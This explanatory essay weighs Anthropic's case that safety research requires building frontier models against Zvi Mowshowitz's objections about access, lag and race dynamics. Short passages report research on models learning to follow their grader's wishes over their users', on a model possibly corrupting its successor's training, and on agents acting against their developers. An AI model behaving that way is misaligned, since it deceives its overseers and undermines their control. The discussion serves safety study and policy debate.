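# Zvi Mowshowitz's objections to Anthropic's case that safety research needs frontier models

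## Anthropic's argument for building frontier models

The AI company Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI models, even though it says AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history. Its leaders argue that researchers need to study powerful AI to learn how to make it safe, and that a leading company can also influence its rivals to adopt better practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger at least as seriously as they do, asks whether building these models speeds up the competition that makes AI hard to handle safely.

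Anthropic was founded by former employees of OpenAI who left at the end of 2020. It is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and sells access to a family of models called Claude. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first reserved it for safety research, meaning work on making AI systems do what their makers intend and on detecting when they do not. It released Claude to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

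Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was previously vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations event in early 2025, he said that he and his cofounders left because they did not think OpenAI's leadership was serious about building AI the right way. He also said that Anthropic held Claude back for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, and that he thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

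Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional Magic: The Gathering player, writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, where he covers AI news weekly and often answers company leaders passage by passage. He does not oppose Anthropic on everything. Amodei (2026), *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the dangers of AI at length, and Mowshowitz's reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it in many respects a good essay and "a mild positive update on Anthropic". In *Claude's Constitutional Structure* he summarizes the company's case in two sentences: powerful AI is coming, is highly dangerous and is important to get right, so it is important that Anthropic builds it first and in the right way. The word "first" is slightly stronger than Anthropic's own wording, since the company argues for being at the frontier but not necessarily in the lead.

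### The six premises

Anthropic published *Core views* in March 2023. That August Amodei defended the same position at more length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Neither source numbers its steps, but the reasoning, filled out with Anthropic's later statements, comes to this:

1. Researchers can test many safety methods only on capable models.
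2. They therefore need frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, or something close to them.
3. A company that puts safety first should therefore build its own.
4. Building them takes so much money that the company needs commercial revenue.
5. A company at the frontier also influences its rivals.
6. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic takes part.

Premises 1 to 3 form an argument about research, and premise 5 forms a separate one about influence. Someone could reject the first argument and still accept the second. Premise 6 lets Anthropic compare a world where it builds frontier models with one where only other companies do, rather than one where nobody does.

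### Why safety research needs capable models

Anthropic concedes that careful experiments don't by themselves require big models, and that researchers could conceivably learn everything they need from small ones. It doesn't believe they can in practice, because large models differ in kind from small ones and some of the differences appear suddenly. Amodei told Patel that a model's average error at predicting the next word falls so smoothly with size that researchers can sometimes forecast it to several significant figures. It is much harder to forecast when a particular ability, such as arithmetic or coding, will arrive. He compared this to predicting the weather on a particular day, which can't be done the way averages can.

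*Core views* adds four more specific reasons:

- Many of the most serious problems might arise only in models near human level, and it is hard to work on a problem that no available model has.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- The models that worry Anthropic are future ones, so it needs to see how methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expects that only large models can supply that evidence.

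Anthropic says it does not know how hard safety will be, and it plans for a range of scenarios. If the problem is hard but solvable, frontier research is meant to find the solutions. If it is essentially unsolvable, the company sees its role as showing that safety techniques fail and "sounding the alarm" so that the world's institutions can stop anyone from building dangerous AI. On this view, a safety-minded company with capable models is useful even if its own methods do not work, so the case does not rest on optimism.

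In the 2023 interview, Amodei argued that in every area where researchers had got safety methods to work at all, they had needed strong models.

His main example was debate. Developers usually train chatbots with human feedback. People compare answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. That stops working when the answers are too hard for people to check. In a debate, two models argue before a human judge, each trying to expose the errors in the other's case. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning model. The hope is that the judge can recognize a subtle error when a model points it out, even if they could never have found it alone.

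In 2018, Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI wrote papers on debate and a related idea called amplification. They expected these methods to take over where human feedback was no longer enough. When researchers tried to stage debates, the quality of the models limited them. If two models ramble or contradict themselves, the judge's verdict carries little information about who was right, and training on it teaches the models little. Amodei said that a debate coherent enough to be useful requires models at the current frontier, and on some topics perhaps beyond it.

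He concluded from this that anyone can invent methods like debate without a frontier model, but that invention is "a very small fraction of what needs to be done". The rest is finding out whether a method works and what goes wrong with it, and people who try methods in practice find problems that nobody anticipated.

The second example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed. The developer writes a list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and those choices replace much of the human feedback. Each step requires the model to understand a principle written in ordinary language and apply it to a case. A weak model does this badly, so an experiment with one reveals little about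 the method. That is why *Core views* describes Constitutional AI and debate as methods that "can only work on large models".

Some critics had told Amodei that Constitutional AI would obviously never solve the whole problem, so it hardly mattered how well it worked on current models. He neither agreed nor disagreed, but he thought they were overconfident. In his view, researchers learn what will and won't work by experimenting, which is how he and others had found the regular relation between a model's size and its performance.

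The third example is interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior. Amodei admitted that this was perhaps the one area where researchers had made a lot of progress without frontier models. But OpenAI had recently used GPT-4, then its strongest model, to interpret the far weaker GPT-2. Researchers gave GPT-4 passages of text that made one small component of GPT-2 respond, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the component seemed to detect. GPT-4 then used that description to predict the component's responses to other text, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the actual responses. People could do the same work by hand, but not for hundreds of thousands of components, so the researchers needed a strong model even though they were studying a weak one. Anthropic had also found the technique useful.

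Amodei described scaling and safety as "two snakes that are coiled with each other", and said he kept finding them more closely linked than he had expected. Three years earlier, he had not thought this would be so true of interpretability. His explanation was that intelligence is useful, including for judging other intelligence, and he said it might some day do the safety research itself.

### From needing a model to running a company

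A safety-minded group could do research without building a model, by studying another company's model with permission. *Core views* argues in a footnote that access through an API, the interface by which outside programmers send a model text and get its replies, is not enough for some of this work. Interpretability research needs the numbers inside the model, and research on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of training a model further, requires changing the model. Anthropic concludes that it must develop systems internally. It also thinks that research alone is not enough, and that somebody has to build an organization that knows how to put new safety findings into real products quickly.

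Frontier models have also become far more expensive to train. When Amodei and his colleagues first measured how models improve with size, the models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, which he told CFR was "academic grant budget level". In August 2023, Patel suggested a figure of around $100 million for GPT-4 or Claude 2, and Amodei confirmed that general order of magnitude. Anthropic kept up through revenue. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 conversation with Patel, Amodei said revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025.

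In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that this money directly serves the mission because commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence on policy and industry norms. Amodei calls the hope behind this influence the "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices push its rivals to adopt them too. The same document contains the clearest statement of premise 6. It describes building a technology one considers dangerous as "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

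Anthropic has always acknowledged that its bet carries risks. *Core views* says that safety-motivated research could accelerate dangerous technology and that the company must make every effort to avoid this, so Anthropic generally does not publish its work on making models more capable. *Core views* also says that vital research will slow dramatically if excessive caution keeps the most safety-conscious researchers on models far behind the frontier. At its strongest, the argument is that staying behind is also risky, and that people tend to overlook this risk because nobody is blamed for research that never happened.

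### Three courses at $10 billion

Patel then asked what Anthropic would do in two or three years, when its giant competitors would be spending $10 billion on a single training run. Amodei's answer had three parts.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could drop behind the frontier. If it could not afford to keep up, or if the other downsides were too great, it should not try, and would instead see what it could learn from less advanced models. He thought it would learn something, but was skeptical that it would learn enough, or fast enough, to be worth it.

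Or it could find a way to stay and accept the trade-offs. He believed these were better than they looked because of the race to the top. He called them positive on balance, though he granted that there was a lot on both sides.

The remaining option was for everyone to slow down. He thought training runs on that scale might arrive at about the same time as a real chance of serious danger. He expected the danger to come first from misuse, especially help with biological weapons, and soon afterward from AI systems acting on their own. One company might then decide not to scale up as fast as it could, several might agree to hold back, or governments might force them to. He said that Anthropic would support a slowdown and that he hoped for one, because it would spare the company the choice between weak research and an uncomfortable race.

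By early 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the industry was getting to the $10 billion level. Anthropic had not fallen behind and the industry as a whole had not slowed down, so Anthropic was on the second course.

### What Amodei kept and what he changed

Amodei's doubts about the third course grew for some time. At CFR he could imagine the United States and its allies passing laws that created some restraint, but he found it hard to imagine the United States and China slowing down much when the economic and military stakes were so large. He thought strong evidence of imminent danger might change that. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, he more bluntly called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He favored voluntary steps by companies plus limited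 rules, and would wait for stronger evidence of concrete danger before asking for more. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

In September 2026 Amodei changed his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that work on the risks can catch up. One of his two reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since roughly that summer. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned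 the US government for regulation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also backed a voluntary slowdown.

The change is real but smaller than it sounds. In 2023 Amodei hoped for the third course, and now he was asking the whole industry to take it. But he was asking for a slower pace, not a halt, and he expected progress to still seem fast. He also kept most of the older argument. He wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or hands it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's answer was still a "middle way" of building carefully and succeeding commercially, so that companies would compete on safety.

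Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) returned to the question of whether to work on AI at all, which he says had haunted him since before Anthropic existed. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Many actors can now build powerful AI, he argues, so the size of the risk depends heavily on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The essay also proposes principles for legislation that would impose such a requirement.

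## Whether safety research needs the newest models, and needs to own them

Mowshowitz discussed Amodei's August 2023 interview with Patel in the 24th of his weekly AI roundups. He liked much of it, including Amodei's answers on computer security and his willingness to admit confusion about alignment. He was less happy with the answer about $10 billion training runs, in which he took Amodei to be accepting a "devil's bargain" that would require Anthropic to focus largely on making money and racing. He thought people could very easily fool themselves about such a bargain.

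He then raised two questions that Patel had not. If safety research is useful only on the best models, why does Anthropic think today's best model is good enough? And why does Anthropic need to own it? Mowshowitz thought a safety organization could get access to most of the labs' models without much difficulty. He suggested that Anthropic could stay modestly behind, use its own models for some of the work, and ask OpenAI for access when it needed a better one. If that wouldn't work, he wanted to know why.

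### The narrow window

Suppose research on some safety problem becomes useful once models reach a certain level of ability. If the models of six months ago had reached it, a developer six months behind can do the research. If today's best model hasn't reached it, nobody can do the research yet, including that model's owner. Being at the frontier helps only when the level falls between the two, which is why Mowshowitz called the window "so narrow".

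Amodei had partly conceded this when he said that debate might need models beyond the frontier on some topics. For those topics, Anthropic was paying for a frontier model in 2023 and still had to wait for a more capable one.

But Anthropic's case can rest on many levels of ability rather than one. Constitutional AI works at one level, debate needs a higher one, and other methods will need still higher ones. As models improve, they pass these levels one after another, so a frontier developer always has some experiments that have only just become possible. This is a good reply, but it narrows the claim to one about a head start on the newest experiments, since a developer slightly behind can still do all the others.

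Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic's case for needing frontier models contradicted its hope that its current plans might simply work on later models. If methods carry over that easily from one generation to the next, researchers should be able to learn most of what they need from a slightly older model.

Mowshowitz saw some value in experiments on today's models. But he objected to Amodei's neutrality about Constitutional AI, because someone who thinks a method might work can't also accept the critics' view that it never will. He sided with Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, who had said in another interview that current techniques would stop working. Still, Mowshowitz wrote that trying hopeless things can be useful for seeing how they go wrong, and that such methods may help a little along the way. He therefore accepts much of premise 1, and mainly disputes how new the model has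 to be and who has to build it.

### What a lag costs

"Modestly behind" is vague, but recent measurements can put rough numbers on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. On a newer and harder set of tasks, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

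The following calculation is neither METR's nor Mowshowitz's. If the same pace holds on the harder tasks, a developer that trails by L months has a best model with a time horizon of about 27 × 2^(−L/3.6) hours:

| Lag | Time horizon of the developer's best model |
|---|---|
| None | 27 hours |
| 3 months | about 15 hours |
| 6 months | about 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | about 2.7 hours |

A six-month lag is roughly the difference between a model that can do three days of a programmer's work and one that can do one day's. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from two sets of tasks. A time horizon also doesn't directly measure deception or the other behavior that safety researchers care about.

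A developer that stays six months behind will have its own 27-hour model in six months, so the lag delays experiments but doesn't prevent them. The delay stays at six months however many experiments the developer runs.

Whether a six-month lag matters depends on how early a problem appears before it becomes dangerous. If a failure first appears in a harmless form nine months before models are capable enough for it to be dangerous, a frontier developer has nine months to study it, and a developer six months behind has three. With two years of warning, the slower developer still has 18 months, which may be plenty. With four months of warning, it first sees the failure in its own models two months after the failure has become dangerous in the frontier developer's models.

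Anthropic replies that learning on older models is too slow. This assumes that new abilities can bring new failures abruptly, sometimes with little warning. Amodei told Patel that his own theories had been wrong about most things, which was one reason he trusted experiments more. But a reader of *Core views* argued in a 2023 comment that if nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do, developers should stop scaling until they work out what changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

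There is evidence that larger models differ in ways that matter. In a 2023 study that Mowshowitz called fascinating, Anthropic researchers traced which training texts had most influenced a model's answers. For one question, the most influential text for a model with 810 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) merely shared a short phrase with the question. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was on a related theme. When the researchers translated a question into Korean and Turkish, the English texts had almost no influence on the smallest model and a strong influence on the largest. Someone who had studied only the small model would have badly misjudged how the large one generalizes. The researchers needed models of different sizes but not the newest one, since their largest had less than a third as many parameters as GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained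 in 2020.

Researchers may also be able to detect problems in weaker models before those problems show up in the models' behavior. Amodei told Patel that the probability a model assigns to the right answer to an addition problem can climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model starts getting the sum right. Mowshowitz asked whether researchers could look for problems in the same way. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving some harmful answer, researchers would need about a million tries to see it once. But the model calculates a probability for each word as it writes, so anyone who can see those probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly and check whether it grows from one model to the next.

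An Anthropic researcher answering comments on *Core views* suggested something similar for early hints of deception, and said the company studied some failures in models much less capable than their overseers. But researchers have to know which answer to look for. By Mowshowitz's account of the interview, Amodei thought that if AI goes badly wrong, it may well be in a way nobody anticipated.

Release dates also understate the lag, because companies often use their models internally for a long time before selling them. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, points out that some of the worst risks may arise in that period, for instance if a model tries to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, says that tests of finished models could not have caught incidents such as the 2026 breach of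 Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the trouble began much earlier in development. This supports Anthropic's view that being late is a serious disadvantage. But Apollo proposes that companies let outsiders in earlier, which doesn't involve those outsiders building a model.

### Studying someone else's model

Outside researchers can have different degrees of access to a model. At minimum, they can send it text and read its replies. A company can also show them the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers), the numbers inside it, or saved versions from partway through training. It can also let them train the model further. *Core views* rejected API access as insufficient for some work, which is a fair objection if researchers can only exchange text with the model, but a much weaker one if they have the fullest access. Anthropic's head of training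 made a similar distinction in a 2024 interview. He said that anyone can invent new tests and that people can do a lot with a public model, but that it is easier to find the limits of a model's abilities inside a company, where researchers can also train it.

Outside researchers already had some access when Mowshowitz asked his question. Anthropic had let selected researchers study Claude since 2022, before it went on sale, and OpenAI had supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But the conditions were strict. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviewed and approved what its testers published, and its contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

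Anthropic and OpenAI, though rivals, tested each other's released models for signs of misalignment in the summer of 2025, and both published their findings that August. So Anthropic could get some access to OpenAI's models by asking, although only to released ones.

Anthropic began giving a team from METR much deeper, employee-like access in the autumn of 2026, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or details of how Anthropic designs its models.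 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

Redactions can still remove a lot. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had a broader right to remove any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

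OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements of varying scope with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

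Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter terms. Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but the full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

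In September, Altman had promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad the program existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, and thought the four organizations were good choices. But he wrote that the program did not meet Altman's promise and looked like a retreat from it. NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

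These agreements make Mowshowitz's suggestion more plausible than it was in 2023, but they don't quite fit it. He imagined Anthropic as the visitor, but a company that trails the frontier by a few months and sells its own models is still a competitor, and Anthropic itself edited METR's report to protect its secrets from competitors. Also, most of the visitors are there to check the host's models and safeguards, with limited scope and time. Amodei's case rests on more open-ended work, in which researchers try a method, watch it fail, change it and train the model again. Goodfire will come closer to that by studying the insides of OpenAI's models and helping OpenAI's researchers debug training, but Mowshowitz remarked that this looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

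### Three studies from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 OpenAI studied how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, which it was about to let anyone download and modify. Its researchers trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in areas such as biology and hacking. The work did not need a frontier model, since gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's best, but it was done by the company that had built the model. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiment, because few organizations other than major labs have the equipment and expertise to repeat it, and the reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. The example counts against the idea that small nonprofits could do all safety research through access to models. It counts less against Mowshowitz's view, because the modestly slower Anthropic he has in mind would still be a major lab.

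In 2026, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please whoever grades it (Højmark et al., *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and looked at whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often. By then o3 was more than a year old, so a developer well behind the frontier could have run a similar experiment on its own models. Apollo relied on OpenAI for the saved versions and the chance to train them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists the study among several that Apollo has done jointly with OpenAI.

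Only the third study needed the newest models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions, so it had to examine the models those companies were using at the time. METR had built none of them, but each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

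None of the three required the researchers to own a frontier model, which supports Mowshowitz's view. But the sample is small and doesn't include the long cycle of trial and error on a new safety method that Amodei thinks matters most. It also leaves out any research that a company refused to allow.

Each study also depended on another company, or the researchers' own, having built the model. Anthropic itself says that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part. If that is right, there will be frontier models to study even if Anthropic doesn't build them, which makes this dependence less of a problem for Mowshowitz. But Anthropic would lose control over the terms of access. OpenAI can decide how long Transluce stays and which models it may write about, whereas Anthropic's researchers don't need a rival's permission to study Claude. If every safety-minded developer stayed behind the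 frontier, they would all need permission from the companies that had chosen to go ahead.

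## Whether Anthropic's models speed up the race

Much of Anthropic's case depends on premise 6, that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part. If it would arrive on the same date without Anthropic, even a modest amount of safety research counts in favor of the company's frontier models. If Anthropic brings that date forward, its research has to make up for the lost time. Mowshowitz has argued since 2023 that Anthropic drives competition, though he has been less sure what to conclude about the company.

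### How one developer speeds up another

The most direct way for Anthropic's models to speed up the race is by putting pressure on rivals to release sooner. When a rival releases a better model, a company may bring forward its own next release. It can't easily shorten training, because the new model has to beat the rival's, so it may cut back on safety testing. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic still puts some of this pressure on OpenAI, because so few companies compete at the frontier. But releasing a model early doesn't necessarily speed up development. If OpenAI releases a finished model three months ahead of schedule and builds the next one at the usual pace, the public gets a less tested model, but dangerous AI arrives no sooner.

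Investment can speed up the race. A new company that reaches the frontier shows investors that others can too, and more money buys larger training runs sooner. Anthropic's defenders reply that much of its money would have gone into AI anyway, either to startups that care less about safety or, in Google's case, into Google's own models. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who also funds safety research, believes the company would have raised as much without him. Even if he is right about his own money, that doesn't show that the industry would have attracted as much investment without Anthropic.

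Rivals can also learn Anthropic's methods from published research, from departing employees, or by working out from a model's behavior how the company trained it. Anthropic generally keeps its work on capabilities to itself, and the LessWrong post's guess is that fairly little of this work leaks. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. According to the post, Anthropic had apparently revealed little about them until OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had thoroughly exposed the approach.

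Anthropic's reputation for safety may also draw engineers into frontier work that they would otherwise have avoided. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Mowshowitz estimated that hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people were directly advancing the most dangerous capabilities, and he urged anyone who shared his fears not to join them. He thought a safety job at a frontier AI company could be reasonable, and that people could reasonably consider a job at Anthropic in particular if they investigated it themselves and were ready to quit when asked to do something harmful. The usual objection to refusing frontier work is that people who worry less about AI will do it instead, and progress will slow only slightly.

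### From the first Claude to Claude 3

Anthropic's early record is fairly good. It held Claude back in 2022 and released it only after ChatGPT had set off the commercial race. But one commenter in an online discussion of that decision believed that OpenAI employees had heard how good Claude was, and gave a 30% chance that this was a substantial part of why OpenAI developed ChatGPT. The commenter was guessing about the effect of a rumor, but if the guess is right, withholding a product doesn't stop rivals from reacting to it.

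In August 2023 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter. He said Google's reaction to ChatGPT might have been ten times as important as anything else, and that Anthropic had done a lot to stay at the frontier only after that. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He thought the product itself was safe, and because few people used Claude, it wasn't obvious to him that having the second-best model mattered much. But he noted that Amodei hadn't mentioned future plans or what Anthropic was telling investors. He still thought Anthropic drove competition forward and would increase it much more by scaling up. In his view, Amodei admitted the effect was above zero and then mostly dismissed it.

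Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. In the announcement, it reported that Opus, the largest of the three models, beat GPT-4 on most common tests, and stated its hypothesis that being at the frontier was the best way to steer AI toward good outcomes. It acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version of GPT-4 scored higher than the one in its table. A reader compiled the published results and found that the newer version beat Opus on every test for which both had scores. The newer version had no published score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which Opus did unusually well.

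People disagreed about whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier at all. One commenter first said that it had not done so substantially, but after using it for a full day decided that it had advanced the frontier at least a little. Mowshowitz thought it had, because Opus seemed to be the best model for at least some purposes, but he called it at most a modest improvement, and an expensive one. He thought releasing it was much less serious than releasing a GPT-5-class model would have been, and better than releasing it before Google's Gemini.

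Mowshowitz was more worried about OpenAI's response. He thought it was now under much more pressure to release GPT-5, or at least something like a GPT-4.5, to win back prestige and customers. He implied that Anthropic had therefore sped up the race.

OpenAI released GPT-4o two months after Claude 3, GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The long wait for GPT-5 is evidence against Claude 3 having sped OpenAI up dramatically, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the schedule would have been without Claude 3.

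### What Anthropic had led people to expect

Many people had believed that Anthropic would not release models that advanced the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had understood from Amodei that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern described a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 that had left the same impression. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones. It would catch up only after somebody else had raised the standard, so that it could stay relevant without feeding the race. Claude 1 and Claude 2 both fitted that policy.

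An Anthropic employee replied that he had never had this impression, even before he joined. He had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, and said that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) now governed those decisions. Someone later asked Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The company said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. This undercuts defenders who had argued from test scores that Claude 3 hadn't moved the frontier.

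Critics also pointed to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". One critic argued that Amodei could not honestly have promised investors a lasting lead while promising Moskovitz that Anthropic would have no meaningful lead. Gwern thought both could be true, because Anthropic could train an excellent model, sell a weaker one, and keep the better one in reserve. If a newcomer spent $10 billion to catch up, Anthropic would cut its prices or release the better model, so nobody would try. That is possible, but it would have been an odd pitch to investors, since it meant promising never to offer a clearly better product than the main competitor.

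Moskovitz and Gwern were recalling private conversations, and Gwern's took place a month before ChatGPT came out. Amodei may have meant what he said and changed course when the market changed. Nobody has pointed to a public promise that Anthropic broke.

Mowshowitz also remembered hearing many times that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and couldn't find a source for it either. He concluded that Anthropic might have kept to its exact words but had worked hard to imply something else. He wrote that an ideal Anthropic would have held back more, "but not so much more than this".

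When Mowshowitz first heard of Anthropic's founding, he mainly thought "oh no, another AI lab". He remained confused about how to think about the company, and found reasons for both optimism and skepticism. Claude 3 raised his opinion of Anthropic's abilities but lowered his opinion of its sense of responsibility.

### At the front in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was no longer following modestly behind. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls the race between OpenAI and Anthropic the most pivotal one in AI and says the two companies are setting the pace. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post, says market competition and the need to pay off debts are driving both companies.

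Competition this close gives some support to Anthropic's claim that others would soon have reached the same level without it. But it doesn't show that OpenAI would have done so as fast without Anthropic as a competitor.

Anthropic also uses its models to build better ones. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the best Claude model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. These gains can make dangerous AI arrive sooner even if no rival reacts to anything Anthropic sells.

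That month the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, called Anthropic the current top lab and accused it of choosing "the opposite of the safe path". Howard argued that a leading company worried about AI improving itself should stop using its top model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. He didn't want a slowdown, and his remedy might not produce one, because rivals could use the model to build something better. But he identified a choice that premise 6 doesn't excuse, since other companies' research doesn't force Anthropic to use its best model to develop a successor.

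### "Others will build it anyway"

Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping the technology is untenable because others would go ahead regardless. In Quartz's summary of his thesis, the prize is so large that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. *When AI builds itself* makes the argument more carefully. Anthropic writes there that a pause by a single company "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't create the wider deliberation the world needs. If the most cautious companies stop and the least cautious catch up, everyone could end up less safe.

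This is a serious argument against expecting much from one company's restraint, but even if someone is certain to build powerful AI, a company can still change when that happens. An early critic of Anthropic made the related point that people who say others would have done it anyway are usually too sure of that. Another successful competitor can persuade others to invest, and at the time of that comment hardly anyone else had released models as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

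Mowshowitz used "Oh Well Back To Racing" as the heading for the last part of his review of Amodei's essay. He believed that the current path was likely to kill everyone, and that the responsible company was offering at most "a slight moderation" in the pace. He objected that Amodei didn't even propose building the means to slow down later, in case the world needed them. He allowed that Amodei might privately favor this and feel unable to say so. He also wrote that Anthropic's commitment to racing was old news that people should already have taken into account.

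His review also quotes Harlan Stewart, another critic, who noticed that Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said it should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. By 2026 Amodei was waiting for stronger evidence of danger.

By that summer it was harder to argue that rivals would keep racing regardless. In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about building the ability to slow AI development deliberately. A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir saved on July 28 has 1,134 entries, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. OpenAI's and Anthropic's official accounts both supported the letter, according to Noahpinion, and Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan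 (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had a shared set of safety standards.

People can support a letter without giving up much, and none of these people work for a Chinese developer. Anthropic says that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded companies in several countries, each able to check that the others had stopped, and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. It expects that it would slow down if others verifiably did. This position is narrower than premise 6, because it implies that the arrival of powerful AI depends partly on what the leading companies, including Anthropic, agree to do.

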